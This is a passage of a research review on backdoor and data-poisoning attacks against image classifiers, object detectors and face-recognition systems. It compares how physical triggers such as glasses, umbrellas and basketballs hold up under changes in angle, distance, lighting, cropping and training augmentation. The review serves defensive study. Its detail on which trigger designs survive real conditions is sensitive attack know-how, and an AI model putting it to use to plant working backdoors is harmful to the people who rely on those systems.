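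*FIDA* (2026), which studies backdoors in face models triggered by makeup and eyebrow changes, acknowledges that semantic triggers are not automatically robust in uncontrolled physical settings. The same passage then claims that such triggers ensure the backdoor works there. The results for the pasted glasses support the first statement and count against the second.

### Evidence from object detectors

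More recent comparisons come mainly from models other than classifiers. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested triggers on an object detector at 144 positions across each image and averaged the results over six attacks. The attacks made the detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that weren't there.

A patch trained in the top left corner succeeded 94.37% of the time in that corner, but 20.54% on average across all positions. A picture of a mug succeeded 94.16% of the time in the corner and 91.35% across all positions. When the attack made every object receive the target label, which is the attack most like misclassification in an ordinary classifier, the patch's success rate fell from 85.23% in the corner to 4.45% across all positions, and the mug's fell from 84.72% to 82.60%.

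Liu and colleagues trained the detector on mugs at many positions and sizes and from several viewpoints but kept the patch in one corner, so this result shouldn't be credited to the mug being a meaningful object. They also inserted every test trigger with software, so the experiment doesn't show how well a real mug would work.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of variety from that of meaning more clearly. They trained a detector on a meaningless patch, alternating it between two positions instead of always using one. The patch itself didn't change, but its average success rate across the image rose from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the two positions. It still worked best near the positions used in training.

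Changing the patch's size had a similar effect. Liu's patch, trained at a width of 50 pixels, succeeded 87% of the time at that width, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. *FlowHijack* (2026) reports success rates above 95% for an object trigger at between half and twice its trained size. These results don't show that objects are generally less sensitive to size, because the *FlowHijack* experiment used a model that controls a robot, and halving a trigger is a much smaller change than the fivefold reduction in Liu's patch.

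Physical tests on detectors also suggest that varied triggers are more robust. *Detector Collapse* (2024) found that triggers with a fixed pattern worked much less often as the distance and angle changed. The paper attributed this to the fixed pattern and switched to generated triggers that varied from image to image. A real basketball could then activate the backdoor.

Patches don't always fail after recapture by a camera, however. Wang and colleagues also planted backdoors in the YOLOv4 detector, with a poisoning rate of 10%. A chessboard patch meant to make objects disappear succeeded 94.68% of the time on digital images and 80.25% after recapture. When the patch was meant to relabel every object as an aeroplane, its success rate fell from 76.17% to 27.31%. A generated lemon remained effective after recapture in both attacks, succeeding 98.74% of the time at making objects disappear and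 79.83% at relabelling them. Wang and colleagues suggest that relabelling is harder to learn because the detector must still find each object and draw its box correctly. A patch backdoor may therefore still work after recapture when its task is easier.

Using real objects as triggers reduced attack success less for this detector than for the dog and food classifiers. Real lemons made objects disappear 97.89% of the time, slightly more often than generated lemons did on digital images. Real lemons caused relabelling 69.72% of the time, compared with 81.46% for generated ones. The 30-point drop in the classifiers therefore doesn't apply to all semantic triggers.

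### The answer depends on the test

A static patch is the most reliable trigger if an attacker can insert it with software and nothing alters the image afterwards. The patch is identical in every image, so the model can learn it almost perfectly. In this case, the common claim that semantic triggers are less robust than patches is correct, although the patch's advantage over a well-chosen object is only a few points.

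A static patch becomes fragile when it is photographed, especially in classifiers. A semantic trigger can be just as fragile if the model learned it from copies of one picture, as the pasted glasses show. Training the model on varied examples of a patch can remove much of this weakness, so a comparison between a varied object and a fixed patch reflects differences in training more than differences between the triggers.

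A semantic trigger that the model has learned from varied examples still works well after being printed and photographed, but it is often less reliable when it appears as a real object the model hasn't seen. In Wang's classifiers, such objects activated the backdoor about 60% to 65% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%. Testing only edited images would therefore overestimate the threat from real flowers, though a defender who assumes that all semantic triggers are weak would underestimate it.

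Almost all of this evidence concerns added objects. Han and colleagues found that a smile survived rotation far better than a corner patch, but they edited the smile into generated faces. None of these experiments compares a patch with a natural attribute photographed on a new subject, such as green paint on a car the model has never seen.

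## How much do pose, distance and lighting weaken a physical trigger?

Turning a physical trigger away from the camera, or moving it a few metres back, can reduce a backdoor's success rate from about 90% to almost nothing. The success rate fell most in models whose training images showed the trigger in much the same way each time. The effect of lighting is less certain because researchers have usually changed lighting together with angle and distance.

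### Glasses seen from the side

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) included an early test with real objects. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in black sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. Their face-recognition model classified each face as one of 1,283 people.

To test the attack on one friend, the researchers kept that friend's five photographs out of training and gave the target label to the 20 photographs of the other four. The attack also needed digital images, so they added up to 180 faces from an existing collection, with a picture of the same glasses faintly blended in.

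With only 20 digital images added to the training set, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two of the friends. For each of the other three, they still failed in at least one photograph with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were a weaker trigger, but with 80 poisoned images they worked in at least one photograph of every friend.

Chen and colleagues report that the backdoor could be activated even by photographs in which the head is turned so far that almost only the side of the glasses shows, but they don't give success rates by angle. The training data contained no photographs of the tested friend, but it probably included side views of the glasses, because the other friends' photographs also covered five angles. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor can carry over to a new face, but provides little evidence about angles missing from training. With five photographs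 per person, a single failure lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the differences between people may be due to one or two photographs.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues worked with many more photographs. They took 3,205 pictures of their ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of the seven objects. They started with three networks already trained on a large collection of faces and retrained only the last layers. At a poisoning rate of 25%, this works out at about 140 photographs of each object for training and 240 for testing. These are the success rates, averaged over ten models that each had a different volunteer as the target:

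| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six of the objects worked as triggers 81% to 100% of the time. Earrings, which hang at the edge of the face, worked 58% to 85% of the time. The 85% is the least reliable of the earring figures because the DenseNet model that produced it correctly identified only 63% of the faces without a trigger. Wenger and colleagues also found that models with an earring backdoor tended to mistake clean faces for the target person, so some of the 85% is probably ordinary error.

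Wenger and colleagues pool their indoor and outdoor photographs and don't report attack success by angle or lighting. The range of poses was probably narrow, since they compare their pictures to a set of celebrity portraits that they describe as "mostly straight-on, well-lit headshots". They also split each object's photographs at random between training and testing, so many test photographs probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

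A small video test came closer to real use. Researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place with a different phone. The backdoor worked on 95% of the faces cropped from the video, compared with 98% of the original photographs. This suggests that a new camera and background barely weaken the trigger when the person and the bandana stay the same. The study doesn't report what happens when the head turns or the light fades.

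Some triggers held up better than others when the attack was weaker. When Wenger and colleagues combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only the volunteers' part of the data, the sunglasses still worked 100% of the time, the bandana 98%, the dot stickers 85% and the white tape 68%. A trigger that has already lost strength this way is more likely to fail when the photograph is poor, though they didn't test the two problems together.

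They also tried a yellow emoji sticker on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, and reported success above 90% at a poisoning rate of 10%. This result is hard to interpret because all the clean pictures came from the public ImageNet dataset, while the researchers took all the pictures with stickers in their own surroundings. The model could have learned to recognize their rooms or camera instead of the sticker.

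*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger collection of 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, taken with and without seven accessories, in different weather and from different angles and distances. Its main results also pool these conditions, so they don't show how much each one weakens the trigger. The paper uses a clean-label attack, in which the attacker makes faint changes to photographs of the target person that push the model towards features of the trigger. The poisoned images never show the trigger itself.

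With Dao and colleagues' strongest method and 5% of the target person's photographs poisoned, sunglasses worked 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the wearer and the target. A tennis ball in photographs of cats worked only 5% to 13% of the time. The researchers suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, which matter for recognizing a face, while a ball leaves the cat's features visible. A low rate in this kind of attack may reflect weak training as much as difficult photographs, so it isn't comparable with Wenger's figures.

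### Easy and difficult photographs

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) criticized the seven-object study for testing people who faced the camera at a suitable distance, and set out to test harder conditions. Their model recognized 100 people, and they poisoned about 0.5% of its 10,000 training photographs. The triggers were a black paper square six centimetres wide, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses.

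They trained the model in two ways. In one, the poisoned photographs stayed as they were. In the other, which they call PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), the training program altered these photographs afresh in every round:

- It scaled them to between 0.8 and 1.2 times their size, to imitate a change of distance.
- It tilted them by up to 90 degrees, sideways or up and down, to imitate a turned head.
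- It rotated them in the plane of the picture.
- It changed their brightness.
- It added random noise.

In each round, each photograph had a 50% chance of being left without these changes, so that the model would also learn the trigger's normal appearance. Xue and colleagues then photographed people with the real triggers in a "simple" scene with ideal conditions and a "complex" scene that combined several difficulties. The table shows average success rates.

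| Trigger | Simple, ordinary training | Simple, PTB | Complex, ordinary training | Complex, PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

With ordinary training, the glasses did as badly in the complex scene as the paper shapes. Varying the training images helped both by about the same amount. Being a recognizable everyday object gave the glasses no advantage, which agrees with the earlier result for pasted glasses. The rates in the simple scene were similar to Wenger's, so Wenger's high rates probably apply to good conditions.

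Adding more poisoned images did not make up for a lack of variety. In a separate test with one target person and 50 poisoned images, Xue and colleagues got a success rate of 90% in the complex scene with PTB and 15% without it. The rate without PTB stayed low even when they added more poisoned images.

Xue and colleagues report no success rates for angle, distance or light alone, with or without PTB, so it is unclear which of them weakened the trigger. They also don't give the angles, distances or light levels in the complex scene. Each average comes from five runs with 20 photographs per setting. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 35% with ordinary training and from 60% to 95% with PTB, so the improvement is clear even though the exact averages are uncertain.

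The image transformations imitated physical changes fairly crudely. Scaling a picture to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size corresponds to standing between 25% farther away and about 17% closer. Tilting a flat photograph makes the glasses narrower but doesn't reveal their side. The transformations still helped, for reasons discussed with the effects of augmentation. They also require more access than ordinary poisoning, because someone who only contributes photographs can't change them again in every round of training.

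### Turning the trigger

Of the three factors, angle has the best evidence, but the clearest measurements come from object detectors. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested a backdoor that disables a detector altogether, making it either report many false objects or miss the real ones. The researchers filmed each trigger from five zones spanning 15 to 165 degrees around it and recorded how often the backdoor worked. The trigger appears to have faced the camera in the middle zone.

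Four of the triggers were flat, fixed patterns. The fifth was a real basketball, and for this one the detector was trained on generated basketballs that varied from picture to picture.

| Trigger | Outermost zone | Next zone | Middle zone | Next zone | Outermost zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 4.69% | 18.11% | 88.41% | 16.80% | 5.67% |
| Cartoon cat | 14.68% | 64.29% | 92.94% | 61.90% | 14.76% |
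| Chessboard | 16.62% | 67.45% | 93.08% | 65.59% | 15.40% |
| Flat basketball picture | 15.01% | 54.83% | 94.95% | 60.27% | 14.29% |
| Real basketball | 58.45% | 84.96% | 91.53% | 86.32% | 60.03% |

Three of the flat patterns worked slightly better than the real ball in the middle zone, but all four did far worse at the sides. The flat picture of a basketball is the most useful comparison because it shows the same object. It lost about 80 points between the middle and outermost zones, compared with about 32 for the real ball.

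Varied training may explain much of this difference, but the shape of the trigger changed too. At 15 degrees, a camera sees a flat picture at about a quarter of its full width, whereas a ball looks round from every side. A fairer test would train one detector on varied basketballs and another on copies of a single picture, then show both the same real ball. The ball also became less effective as a trigger, which suggests that something else changed as the camera moved, perhaps the background or the light.

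The percentages are also less precise than they look. *Detector Collapse* describes each one as the share of 100 consecutive frames, which should be a whole number. The table's fractional values are therefore probably averages of several measurements that the paper doesn't describe. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 100 of them show how the detector responded to that scene and provide much less evidence than 100 separate photographs would.

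*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used a trigger that turning hardly affects. Its detectors mislabelled a person standing under an umbrella as a stop sign. The researchers found 1,779 suitable photographs among the 118,287 in MS-COCO, a standard training collection for detectors, and changed only the labels. Because the trigger needs no unusual object in the scene, it is closer to a natural attribute than sunglasses or a basketball are.

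They then filmed a person with an umbrella in six videos and tested two detectors on every frame. At an angle of 0 degrees, the person faced the camera.

| Light | Distance | Angle | ASR, YOLOv3 | ASR, YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 100% | 100% |
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| Strong sunlight | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 99.57% | 99.86% |
| Outdoor shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | 0° | 99.85% | 100% |
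| Indoor | 5.5 m | −180° to 180° | 99.92% | 95.70% |
| Indoor | 1–17 m | 0° | 98.65% | 99.52% |

In the fifth video, the person turned all the way round while the light and distance stayed the same, so only the angle changed. The backdoor lost almost nothing in one detector and about four points in the other. Zhao and colleagues credit the stable positions of the two objects, since an umbrella stays above the head however the person turns. The detector's ordinary training may matter just as much, because it has already taught the detector to find people and umbrellas from many sides. The team didn't film a fixed pattern in the same conditions, so we can't tell how much worse it would have done.

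The way the person held the umbrella did affect the result, and for this trigger it seems to matter more than viewpoint. In three more videos, all shot indoors at 5.5 metres, the umbrella moved in and out of the required position. The success rate was 98% to 99% in two of the videos and 92% to 96% in the third, which used a different umbrella. Zhao and colleagues traced the failures in the third video to frames in which the umbrella was only just in position. Frames in which it was just out of position caused false alarms, in up to 11% of that video's untriggered frames with YOLOv8.

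Liu and colleagues included several views of their mug in training. They report an improvement of 70.81 percentage points when comparing the mug with the corner patch across all positions in the image. This measures the effect of moving the trigger around the image, not tolerance of new viewpoints.

### Moving it away

*Detector Collapse* also measured distance separately, from one to five metres. The fixed patterns stopped working well within this range.

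| Trigger | Nearest zone | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 61.30% | 72.22% | 2.87% | 0% | 0% |
| Cartoon cat | 52.43% | 84.26% | 24.10% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Chessboard | 54.09% | 82.79% | 31.72% | 4.86% | 0% |
| Flat basketball picture | 53.88% | 90.10% | 39.60% | 4.57% | 0% |
| Real basketball | 53.69% | 96.01% | 98.01% | 86.67% | 40.50% |

In the fourth zone, the flat picture of a basketball worked less than 5% of the time, while the real ball worked 87% of the time. If the triggers faced the camera, foreshortening can't explain this gap, so it is better evidence that varied training helps than the gap at the sides is. The paper doesn't give the physical sizes of the ball and the picture, and the comparison would be unfair if the ball was larger.

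All five triggers also worked poorly in the nearest zone, where they looked largest. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a patch worked less well when they enlarged it beyond its trained size. A backdoor trained for one distance may therefore fail when the trigger is too close as well as when it is too far away. Varied training didn't prevent this for the basketball, perhaps because the generated balls were never large enough.

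Zhao's umbrella worked at much greater distances. In the video that varied only distance, the two detectors mislabelled the person in about 99% of frames, at distances of up to 17 metres. The umbrella's size probably explains much of this. A one-metre-wide umbrella at 17 metres looks about as wide as a basketball at four metres, and the basketball still worked reasonably well at about four metres.

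These results don't apply directly to face recognition. A detector receives the whole scene, so a distant trigger covers fewer pixels of its input. A face-recognition system usually finds the face first, crops it and enlarges it to a standard size. Sunglasses then cover the same share of the picture whether the person stands at one metre or five. However, the camera records less detail of a distant face, and enlarging the image can't restore it.

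Wenger's tests with blur, compression and noise indirectly measured the effect of losing detail. Sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, still worked as triggers when the model had trouble recognizing clean faces. For some of the smaller objects, the success rate fell roughly in step with clean accuracy. This suggests that large accessories would still work at a moderate distance, though a model confused by blur can choose the target label by accident.

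The 2017 results with glasses also suggest that image detail matters. Chen's main network shrank every face to 47 by 55 pixels, which leaves very little of a thin frame, while a second network used 224 by 224 pixel images. For one of the friends, the reading glasses worked in all five photographs when the second network was trained with 20 poisoned images, but not when the first was trained with 200. Resolution is only a possible explanation, because the second network was also trained on a much larger set of faces and the two networks performed similarly overall.

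### Changing the light

The evidence is weakest for lighting. Chen's experiment didn't vary it systematically, Wenger's mixed indoor and outdoor photographs, and Xue's combined it with every other difficulty. Zhao and colleagues say earlier physical triggers were unreliable because light and viewpoint changed, and cite Xue's study among others. But angle and distance alone could have defeated the backdoor in Xue's complex scene.

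Zhao's own videos come closest to a lighting test. In two of them, the person faced the camera from 4 to 12 metres away, once in a backlit corridor and once outdoors in shade and strong sunlight. The backdoor worked in at least 99.85% of frames in both, about the same as indoors. Distance varied along with the light, but the success rates were so high that neither can have weakened the trigger much.

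However, an umbrella above a person is easy to recognize in poor light because its outline stays visible against a bright background even when its colour and pattern disappear. A backdoor that depends on green paint has no such outline, and coloured light changes the colour that the model has to recognize. The umbrella results therefore don't show how well that backdoor would work.

Simulated changes in brightness also don't establish how much real lighting weakens a trigger. PTB altered the brightness of the photographs, but sunlight through a window can brighten one lens of a pair of glasses and leave the other in shadow.

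A direct test would be to photograph a parked green car under different lamps without moving the car or the camera, then repeat this with several other green cars. Running an unpoisoned classifier on the same photographs would show how many of the "bird" labels were due to the backdoor. Adding cars of other colours would show whether the lamps made any of them look green enough to activate the backdoor.

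## What happens when a crop removes or moves the trigger?

Turning a trigger or dimming the light leaves the trigger in the photograph, but a crop can remove all or part of it. A crop can also keep the whole trigger but change its position and size. The outcome depends on where the trigger is and how much of the picture it covers, not on whether it is a meaningful object, such as a flower, or a meaningless pattern.

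### How often a random crop keeps the trigger

Suppose a random crop takes a 160-pixel square from a 224-pixel square image. The crop can start at any of 65 columns and any of 65 rows. A 32-pixel trigger in the top left corner stays whole only if the crop starts at the first column and first row, a 1 in 4,225 chance. The crop keeps at least half of the trigger's width for 17 of the 65 starting columns, and at least half of both its width and height about 7% of the time. The same trigger in the centre of the image always stays whole.

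More generally, take a picture of width W, a crop of width c, and a trigger of width l that starts a pixels from the left edge. The chance that the crop keeps the trigger's full width is

$$P(\text{whole}) = \frac{\min(a,\,W-c)-\max(0,\,a+l-c)+1}{W-c+1}.$$

The same formula gives the chance for the height, and multiplying the two gives the chance for the whole trigger. These are the results for the 32-pixel trigger as it moves in from the corner:

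| Distance from both edges | Whole | At least half the width and height | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.02% | 7% | 76% |
| 16 pixels | 7% | 26% | 45% |
| 32 pixels | 26% | 57% | 3% |
| 48 pixels | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| 64 pixels | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The trigger in this example is about as large as those in real experiments. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) pasted a 30-pixel patch at random positions in 224-pixel pictures. A random 160-pixel crop would keep such a patch whole 45% of the time, but almost never if the patch were always in the corner. The same patch can therefore seem more or less likely to survive cropping depending on where the researchers put it.

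An accessory at the edge of the subject lies between the corner and the centre of the picture. Suppose a centred face has a 10-pixel earring on each side, 46 pixels from the edge of the picture and about halfway down. A random crop keeps a given earring whole 72% of the time and both whole 45% of the time, but it never loses both. A pair therefore survives cropping more reliably than a single earring, provided that the model responds to either one alone.

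A wall that fills the background is harder to crop out. If a car covers a 112-pixel square in the middle of the picture and a striped wall fills the rest, the wall makes up 75% of the full picture and between 51% and 58% of every 160-pixel crop. Only a crop that fits tightly around the car would remove it. Faint synthetic triggers that cover much of the picture are hard to crop out for the same reason. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) used a trigger made of scattered pixels and reported an attack success rate of at least 86.7% after random cropping.

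### When the trigger stays but changes

Enlarging the 160-pixel crop back to 224 pixels makes everything in it 1.4 times as wide, so the 32-pixel trigger becomes about 45 pixels wide. A centred trigger can also move up to 45 pixels, a fifth of the picture's width, left, right, up or down. The success rate of Li and colleagues' corner patch fell by more than half after a shift of less than a tenth of the width. So a crop can defeat a backdoor without removing any of the trigger, if the trigger was always in the same place during training.

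Varying the trigger's position in training helps the backdoor work when the trigger moves, but may require more poisoned images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that a patch placed at random in the training images worked equally well at random positions in the test images. But with fewer than about 300 poisoned images in a training set of three million, the attack worked better if the patch stayed in one corner.

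In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) separately measured the effects of moving, resizing and cutting a trigger. They used a face-recognition model that another team had backdoored, with a partly transparent square as the trigger. The backdoor succeeded on 89% of test pictures when the square was unchanged. Pasquini and Böhme then altered the square before adding it to each picture and left the face as it was.

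Enlarging the square, as happens after a crop, reduced attack success much less than shrinking it did. Moving the square usually reduced success too, but moving it towards the centre of the picture increased success. In a second model, which estimated people's ages, moving the square towards the centre did not increase success.

Hiding the outer edge or lower right part of the square did about as much damage as hiding the same number of scattered pixels, but hiding the middle or upper left part did far more. In the age model, all parts of the square mattered about equally. Knowing that a crop keeps half of a trigger therefore isn't enough to predict the success rate.

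Pasquini and Böhme also asked eight volunteers to hold a printed square next to their faces in front of a webcam, at positions and sizes that matched the digital tests. The attack succeeded at a similar rate, though the model was usually less confident. This makes it more likely that the digital results for shifts and size changes also apply to real objects.

In the age model, ordinary errors could be mistaken for a working backdoor. Even with the square completely hidden, the model gave the target label to at least 40% of the pictures. The original model had classified only about 55% of clean pictures correctly, and after the poisoning almost all misclassified pictures received the target label.

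### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how attack success varies with crop size for an object or background trigger in an image classifier. Abad and colleagues focused their comparison on trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cropped their pictures of green cars and striped walls but also rotated them, so their results don't isolate the effect of cropping.

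The closest measurement is in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Contrastive learning takes two random crops of each unlabelled picture and trains a network to produce similar outputs for them. The attack uses pictures that contain both the trigger and an object from the target class. When one crop shows the trigger and the other shows the object, the network learns to produce similar outputs for the trigger and the object, and a classifier built on that network inherits the backdoor.

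As a defence, the researchers took the second crop from a region only slightly larger than the first, so that the two crops rarely separated the trigger from the object. They varied how much larger this region was:

| Enlargement of the region | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 56.3% |
| 30% | 17.1% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary random crops | 89.9% | 61.2% |

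Attack success rose from 17% to 84% between the 30% and 50% crop settings, so a modest change in cropping determined whether the network learned the backdoor. Training without random crops also stopped the attack, but clean accuracy fell to 31%. The trigger was a synthetic 40-pixel patch and the cropping took place during training, so the table doesn't show how a trained classifier would respond to a tightly cropped photograph of a real flower or a striped wall.

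### Why earrings made a weak trigger

Of the seven objects Wenger and colleagues tested as triggers, only earrings worked poorly on most networks. Face tattoos were about as small and worked well, so size doesn't explain the difference. The researchers examined activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a model's output. Even in a model trained with the earring backdoor, the maps centred on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings.

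They then used software to move the earring to different distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three new models for each position. Average attack success fell as the earring moved outwards. In another experiment, they compared three objects on and off the face. They moved the earrings to the middle of the face, and the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck. These are the attack success rates:

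| Trigger | VGG16, on face | VGG16, off face | ResNet50, on face | ResNet50, off face | DenseNet, on face | DenseNet, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 98% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 99% | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 73% | 95% | 100% |

Position clearly matters for VGG16, where the same objects' success rates fell by 18 to 30 points when they moved off the face. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail off the face and report similar conclusions for the other two networks. The DenseNet results don't fit this conclusion well, since sunglasses on the neck worked every time. That model's clean accuracy was only 82%, compared with 98% when the sunglasses were on the face, but ordinary errors on 18% of clean faces can't account for a 100% success rate.

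Moving a trigger off the face lowered clean accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. The researchers suggest that a model that can't use the earring learns to associate something about the poisoned faces themselves with the target label, which would explain why the earring models misclassified clean faces as the target person.

The researchers trained new models for each position, so these experiments show how easily a model learns a trigger at the edge of the face, but not what happens when a crop removes an earring the model has already learned. The networks' earlier layers, which were trained for ordinary face recognition, may also have kept little information about anything beside the face. A classifier trained from the start on whole scenes might learn an off-centre object more easily.

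By contrast, Pasquini and Böhme's backdoor worked best in pictures where the square didn't touch the face, but at least part of this apparent advantage came from the model's ordinary errors. The faces in those pictures were small, and even the original model recognized only 54% of them. When the pictures had no trigger, the backdoored model still gave the target label to 32% of them, compared with 3% to 6% of the other pictures.

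### Hats, scarves and backgrounds in face recognition

Many face-recognition systems first align the picture. A detector marks points such as the eyes, and software then rotates, scales and crops the picture to put those points in standard positions. Alignment keeps a trigger on the face, such as sunglasses, the same size at any distance and makes head tilt matter less, but it also discards most of what surrounds the face.

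*On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that place the eyes a third of the way down a square picture, at 30% and 70% of its width. The crop is therefore 2.5 times as wide as the distance between the eyes. For an adult whose eyes are a typical 63 millimetres apart, it covers about 16 centimetres in each direction, with 5 centimetres above the eyes and 10 or 11 below.

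A crop of this size would keep glasses and most of a face mask. It would probably keep the brim of a low hat but lose the top, and it would lose a scarf unless the person had pulled it up over the chin. Earrings would be at the edge of the crop, and only small parts of a striped wall would remain around the head. Turning the head would tighten the crop, because the eyes look closer together and the software enlarges the face to compensate. At 45 degrees, the crop would cover about 11 centimetres instead of 16.

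If the system's owner crops the training photographs in the same way, a scarf outside the crop never reaches the model. The poisoned photographs are then just mislabelled faces, and the model has no trigger to learn. Expressions avoid this problem because they are part of the face, and Sarkar and colleagues chose facial changes as triggers partly because they spread across the picture. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) includes a red hat among its triggers, but how well a hat works should depend on how much of it the crop keeps.

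Le Roux and colleagues tested whether triggers on the face still work in a complete face recognition system. In one set of attacks, they put the backdoor in the liveness check, a model that rejects printed photographs and replayed videos. Four triggers succeeded at least 99.9% of the time when this model was tested alone. In a complete system, glasses and faint stripes across the face still worked, but a small pattern that software had optimized for the model did not. The researchers think alignment damaged the pattern.

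They also calculated how often two different people with the same trigger would pass every stage and match each other. In one system this figure reached 82.5% for the stripes and 52.5% for the glasses. Cropping explains only part of the loss, since the figure also depends on the detector and the model that compares the faces. The researchers added all these triggers to the face with software, so hats, scarves and backgrounds remain untested.

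Different detectors also crop faces differently. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found that using a different detector reduced attack success by up to 78%, and that success tended to fall further when the crops differed more. Those attacks were adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. The attacker designs the alteration for one particular crop. Poisoned photographs would probably be affected less, because the victim's detector crops them both in training and at test time.

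The detector receives the whole picture, so a backdoor in it can respond to a trigger that the later crop would remove. Le Roux and colleagues trained detectors to report a face wherever a small synthetic square appeared. The system then cropped the picture around the square and passed that crop on as if it were a face. In the system they describe in most detail, these false faces passed the liveness check and matched each other up to 58.1% of the time with a random pattern, and up to 71.8% with stripes.

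## When does augmentation during training weaken a backdoor, and when does it strengthen it?

A random crop that removes the trigger, such as an earring, from a test photograph stops the backdoor for that photograph only, but random crops during training change what the model learns. If the trigger is still visible after augmentation, the model learns to recognize it in more forms. If augmentation removes the trigger, the model trains on an ordinary picture with a false label, which teaches it nothing about the trigger and may make it less accurate.

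### Survival and label noise

If a fraction r of the training images is poisoned, and the trigger survives augmentation in a fraction k of the poisoned images, the effective poisoning rate is rk. The remaining r(1 − k) are mislabelled images without a trigger, known as label noise. With a poisoning rate of 5% and k = 0.4, the effective rate is 2% and the label noise is 3%.

Training programs usually alter each picture anew in every round, so a poisoned picture that loses its trigger in one round can still show it in another. If k = 0.4, each poisoned picture shows its trigger in about 40 of 100 rounds, possibly in a different form each time.

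Whether a fall from 5% to 2% matters depends on how many poisoned examples the model needs to learn the backdoor. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted an ordinary patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 75 mislabelled pictures, or 0.15% of the training set. A patch backdoor like that, starting at 5%, could lose most of its examples and still work. Wang's photographed flowers can lose fewer, since their success rate was still rising between poisoning rates of 5% and 30%.

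The harm from label noise depends on which pictures the attacker mislabels. Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures in ten equal classes, 2,500 of the pictures are poisoned, and the trigger stays visible in 40% of those after augmentation (k = 0.4). If the poisoned pictures come equally from the nine non-target classes, about 3% of the pictures without a visible trigger in each of those classes have the false label. If the poisoned pictures are all cars, 37.5% of the car pictures without a visible trigger have it. A trigger that occurs in only one class, such as green car paint, therefore concentrates the noise in that class, and the owner may notice that the model recognizes cars poorly.

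Augmentation can also create the trigger in clean pictures. If the trigger is a green car, a change of hue can turn a red car green while leaving its correct label, "car". Such pictures are counterexamples to the attacker's rule, and they can outnumber the poisoned ones. Not every augmentation can create every trigger; a flip, for example, can't put sunglasses on a face.

### The averaged training loss

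Training searches for the model parameters θ that make the loss small. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to a picture's label. Ordinary training, as Tsipras and colleagues define it, minimizes the average loss over all the training pictures. Augmented training replaces each picture's loss with an average over random transformations t. With n pictures, it therefore solves

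$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\, t(x_j),\, y_j\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $x_j$ is a picture, $y_j$ is its label and $\mathbb{E}_t$ means the average over t.

The program doesn't calculate this average directly. It draws one transformation per picture in each round, which comes to much the same thing over many rounds. For a poisoned picture, the average splits into two parts:

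$$k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\mid\text{trigger visible}\right] + (1-k)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\mid\text{trigger gone}\right].$$

When the trigger survives augmentation, the model can reduce its loss on the poisoned images by learning a rule that covers every surviving form of the trigger. It can reduce its loss on poisoned images that have lost the trigger only by memorizing them individually or by giving the target label to images without a trigger, which raises the loss on clean images.

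Whether the trigger is added before or after augmentation matters. Li and colleagues stamped their square on the training pictures after shifting them, so k was 1 and the square never varied. An attacker who only contributes pictures to a dataset has to add the trigger first, so the victim's augmentation also acts on the trigger.

The split is a simplification, because augmentation can also partly preserve a trigger. The model may still learn something from half an earring or a faded stripe, but less than it would from the whole trigger.

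### Predictions for four semantic triggers

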